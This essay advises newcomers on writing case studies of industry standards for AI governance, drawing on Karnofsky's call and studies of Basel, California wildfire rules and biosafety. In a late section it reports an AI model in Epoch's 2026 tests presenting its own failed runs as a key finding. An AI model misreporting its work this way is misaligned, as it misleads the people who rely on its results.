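Karnofsky has concluded that it is much easier for regulation to require what AI companies already do than what none of them does yet. The anonymous study of bank stress tests had reached nearly the same conclusion, and its author had applied it to AI. But Karnofsky attributes the lesson to what he has seen in policy discussions, so the resemblance is poor evidence that he learned it from the study.

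Other researchers did similar work. In autumn 2022, more than six months before the call, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security held workshops that used case studies of standards in several industries to draw lessons for AI. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, also drew on the history of other industries, including tobacco. It was published in June 2025, three months before the governor signed the AI law SB 53. This kind of history therefore reached people making AI law through researchers who were not working for Karnofsky.

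## Doing such a study as a first project in AI governance

Karnofsky did not ask for subject expertise, so a case study is a plausible first project for someone entering AI governance. The author only has to find out how one standard works and what effects it had. Much of the evidence is public, people who know the rest will often talk, and strangers can read and check the result. Someone who starts by asking how governments should regulate AI has none of these advantages. Karnofsky's call has closed, but his instructions to authors are still a good brief.

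### Time and pay

Hadshar spent about 40 hours on her overview of biosafety standards and left some of Karnofsky's questions unanswered. Joseph spent about 65 hours, including interviews and writing, on a study of California's wildfires. The Basel study took about six weeks, but its author gave no total in hours.

At Karnofsky's minimum rate of $75 an hour, 40 hours would earn $3,000 and 65 hours would earn $4,875, though 65 hours is above his default limit of 50. If Joseph had been paid at that rate for only 50 hours, his 65 hours of work would have earned him about $58 an hour. He doesn't say what he was paid, if anything. A newcomer should probably plan for 65 hours, since a first study is unlikely to go faster than Joseph's.

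### Choosing a case

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that researchers had mostly picked their cases by intuition. They thought important lessons about how to design an AI regulator were probably missing as a result, however good the individual studies were. Their examples included Anderson-Samways's own study of the American pathogen programme and several others from Karnofsky's list.

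To choose more systematically, they scored American federal agencies on five measures.

| What they wanted to capture | What they counted |
|---|---|
| How restrictive the agency's rules are | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules |
| Expertise | The share of staff with a doctorate |
| Enforcement against powerful companies | The size and number of fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 share index |
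| Use of risk assessment | Terms such as "risk analysis" in the rules |
| Attention to uncertainty | Terms such as "sensitivity analysis" and "fault tree" in the rules |

They put every measure on the same scale and averaged the results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, with nearly twice the score of the Federal Reserve in second place. Almost a fifth of the Federal Reserve's staff have doctorates. The EPA was in the top 5% on all five measures, and its rules contain about 4.8 million of the restricting words. None of the 40 studies on Karnofsky's list is about the EPA, so the search found an agency that intuition had missed. Some of the experts Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed also thought the EPA was relevant to AI because it regulates pollutants that may or may not cause cancer.

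The researchers acknowledge that the scores are good for finding ideas but poor for ranking them. Three of their five interviewees pointed out that an agency's written rules may not reflect what it does day to day. The Food and Drug Administration scored zero for attention to uncertainty, although two interviewees had named it as especially good at dealing with uncertainty. Rules on hemp farming and locomotive horns ranked near the top. The researchers also tried to measure attention to rare catastrophes, the kind of risk that most worried Karnofsky, but discarded the measure because the experts who checked the search terms agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict.

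A bigger limitation for anyone following Karnofsky's brief is that the search covered only American government regulations. It could not have found SA8000 or the private certification of farms, and he most wanted cases in which voluntary standards had shaped later law. He also wanted failures, which a search for high scores isn't designed to find. Even someone who trusts the ranking still has to choose, because the EPA alone has more than 75 regulations in the top 5%, and one regulation is more manageable to study than a whole agency.

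### How the standard works today

Karnofsky wanted each study to start with an exact description of the standard as it now operates, with links to the documents that set it out and explain how it is enforced. Joseph's study shows why an author should read beyond the rules, which can make a standard look much stronger than it is. The rules require a California utility to show that it is carrying out its approved fire plan before it can get a safety certificate. But in 2022 the state auditor reported that a company's success in carrying out its plan did not affect whether it got a certificate. Officials gave the current plan only a limited review because the work was still in progress, and the law did not require them to consider whether the company had carried out its earlier plans.

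After the description come Karnofsky's questions. He didn't expect every study to cover all of them thoroughly.

- How did the standard begin, and did it come before the harm it was meant to prevent?
- Who writes and revises it, and how involved are companies, campaigners and people with a reputation for neutrality?
- Who carries out any audits, how much access do they get, and how does anyone know whether the audits are good?
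- What stops companies from gaming the standard?
- How much does it cost to comply?
- Which companies comply, why do they do it, and what happens to one that stops?
- Has the standard achieved its purpose, and did an early voluntary version influence later regulation?

The questions about audits and gaming need the most persistence, because the first answer is often the official account. California, for example, requires an independent evaluator to check each utility's work, but the utility hires the evaluator from a state-approved list. The credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest.

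### Interviews

Karnofsky was unsure whether reading alone could answer all his questions. Joseph's interviews suggest that it often can't. One expert told him that utilities could submit an analysis of either average or extreme fires, and that they generally chose average ones. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to prevent catastrophes, and an outsider could easily miss it in the documents.

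Interviewees have interests of their own, though. Joseph warned that his might be biased, and their backgrounds support the warning. One had been deputy director of the wildfire safety office, and another was a Stanford scholar who advised the office as a consultant. A third worked for an advocacy organisation that receives money from a state programme for outside experts, and Joseph relied on him for the view that the programme had been important. The fourth was Joseph's father, a lawyer, and none of the four worked for a utility.

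Joseph disclosed all of this and reported the state auditor's criticisms alongside his interviewees' praise. Both habits are worth copying. A study would be better still if it also included interviews with someone from a regulated company and someone who thinks the regulator has failed.

Hadshar had not asked her interviewees for permission to cite them publicly, so she kept them anonymous. This makes some of her evidence hard to weigh. For instance, she reports one expert's opinion that Canada has the best biosafety system in the world, but a reader can't tell whether that expert helped to build it. Asking for permission at the start of an interview avoids this problem, at least with people who are willing to be named.

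### Checking and writing up

Karnofsky asked authors to cite and quote sources for every key claim. This is tedious, but an author who has to find a sentence to quote often discovers that the source doesn't quite support the claim.

The published summary of the Basel study has a few mistakes of this kind. It dates the Basel Committee to 1930, but central bank governors established the committee at the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975, according to *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. The press release announcing the committee, BIS's *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland*, came out on 12 February 1975. The author probably confused the committee with BIS, which does date from 1930. Later in the summary, the author correctly places the committee's creation after the collapse of Herstatt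 in 1974.

Two other mistakes matter more for AI than a wrong date. The author credits Basel II, published in 2004, with extending the accords to market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. The committee had already done this in 1996, in an amendment that also let banks use their own models to calculate part of the capital they needed, subject to strict standards. This use of banks' own models may be the closest parallel in Basel's history to AI companies testing their own systems, but the summary doesn't mention it. The committee later became warier of the models, and in 2017 it limited how far a bank could use them to reduce its capital requirements. Many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis, and the committee had found a worrying amount of variation in how banks calculated them.

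The author also writes that little work goes into ensuring compliance after the committee publishes a standard, because members have already committed themselves. But BIS describes a monitoring programme that began in 2012 and produced progress reports twice a year. By the end of 2016 the committee had reviewed how every member jurisdiction applied the main capital rules, and many had brought their own rules closer to the standard during the process. BIS may overstate how well this worked, since the committee is its own, but it is a reliable source on whether the reviews took place. To their credit, the author calls the full report "fairly scrappy" in the post and asks readers to correct factual errors.

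Karnofsky expected a good study to be 10 to 50 pages long, with the main points in the first one to three. Authors had to make it easy to find the detail behind each point. Joseph published a second version of his study on its own website, with sections that readers could open or skip. Hadshar told readers to read her summary, skim the overview and then turn only to the sections they needed. She also listed the questions she had not answered, and such a list is useful to the next researcher and takes little effort to write.

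### Applying the lessons to AI

An author can get every fact right and still push the analogy too far. The Basel summary draws 27 lessons from the accords, on subjects from consensus to the committee's secretariat. Many are plausible, but no one can tell from one success which of its features produced it. A comparison within a case, such as Joseph's comparison of two utilities under the same liability rule, is more informative.

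It also helps to ask why something worked and whether the same reason applies to AI. The California utilities' no-fault liability comes from a legal doctrine called inverse condemnation, which entitles owners to compensation for damage done to their property for a public purpose. A court applied it to private utilities in 1999. It is hard to see how the doctrine would apply to an AI company, so legislators who wanted the same incentive would probably have to create it. The Basel study puts its lessons for AI under a separate heading and labels them speculative. One is that AI involves malicious actors of a kind that bank regulators do not have to deal with, which may limit how much consensus can achieve.

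### What AI leaves for a person to do

In 2023 Karnofsky read in a language model's answer that standards such as BSL-4, the strictest level of laboratory containment, originated at the Asilomar conference. He could find no source for this, and an expert he asked was fairly sure it was false. The mistake was plausible because Asilomar did lead to safety guidelines. He still found language models quite helpful for this kind of research, but he wanted authors to cite more reliable sources.

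Models are far better now and can do much of the desk research. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how well six models could do its own work, giving them 11 tasks that included drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

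The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgment. Epoch has since tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met its employee standard, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026).

Epoch's tasks were not studies of regulation, so the scores are only a rough guide. Still, writing a case study takes a lot of judgment, especially about which findings matter. A current model could probably have caught the 1930 date, because the official history is online. It might be less dependable at noticing that the 1996 amendment matters more for AI than most of the 27 lessons. It also can't look up what nobody has written down, so interviews are now a larger part of what a human author can add. A newcomer could use the hours that AI saves to talk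 to more people and open every source the model cites. A study that only summarises public documents is much weaker evidence of its author's ability than it was in 2023.

### Does it help a career?

There is little public evidence that these studies worked as first projects in AI governance. Several of the authors were already working in research organisations. Hadshar did her biosafety study for Arb Research, a consultancy working for Karnofsky. Heninger was at AI Impacts. IAPS published the study of the pathogen programme, and by April 2024 it employed Anderson-Samways as a research analyst. Joseph and the Basel author don't mention a research post when introducing their work, but they don't describe it as a first project either. One person wrote six of the 40 studies on the list and another wrote three, though they may have agreed to write several from the start.

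The best-documented follow-up to any of the studies is the IAPS search, in which Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose what to measure partly based on what they had learned from doing earlier case studies. So one study can lead to more ambitious research, but this doesn't show that it leads to a job. Even if many of the authors now work in AI policy, people who volunteer for this kind of research may have gone into the field anyway.

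The project gave authors a reason to contact experts, and the Basel author also got early feedback from Karnofsky. Someone starting now doesn't have Karnofsky's funding or attention, so they should look for an interested reader before choosing a case. The best reader would be someone drafting or enforcing AI rules who can say which question they need answered. For example, officials in Illinois might well want to know how another industry pays its auditors without compromising their independence, if the study reaches them before the state's audit requirement takes effect.
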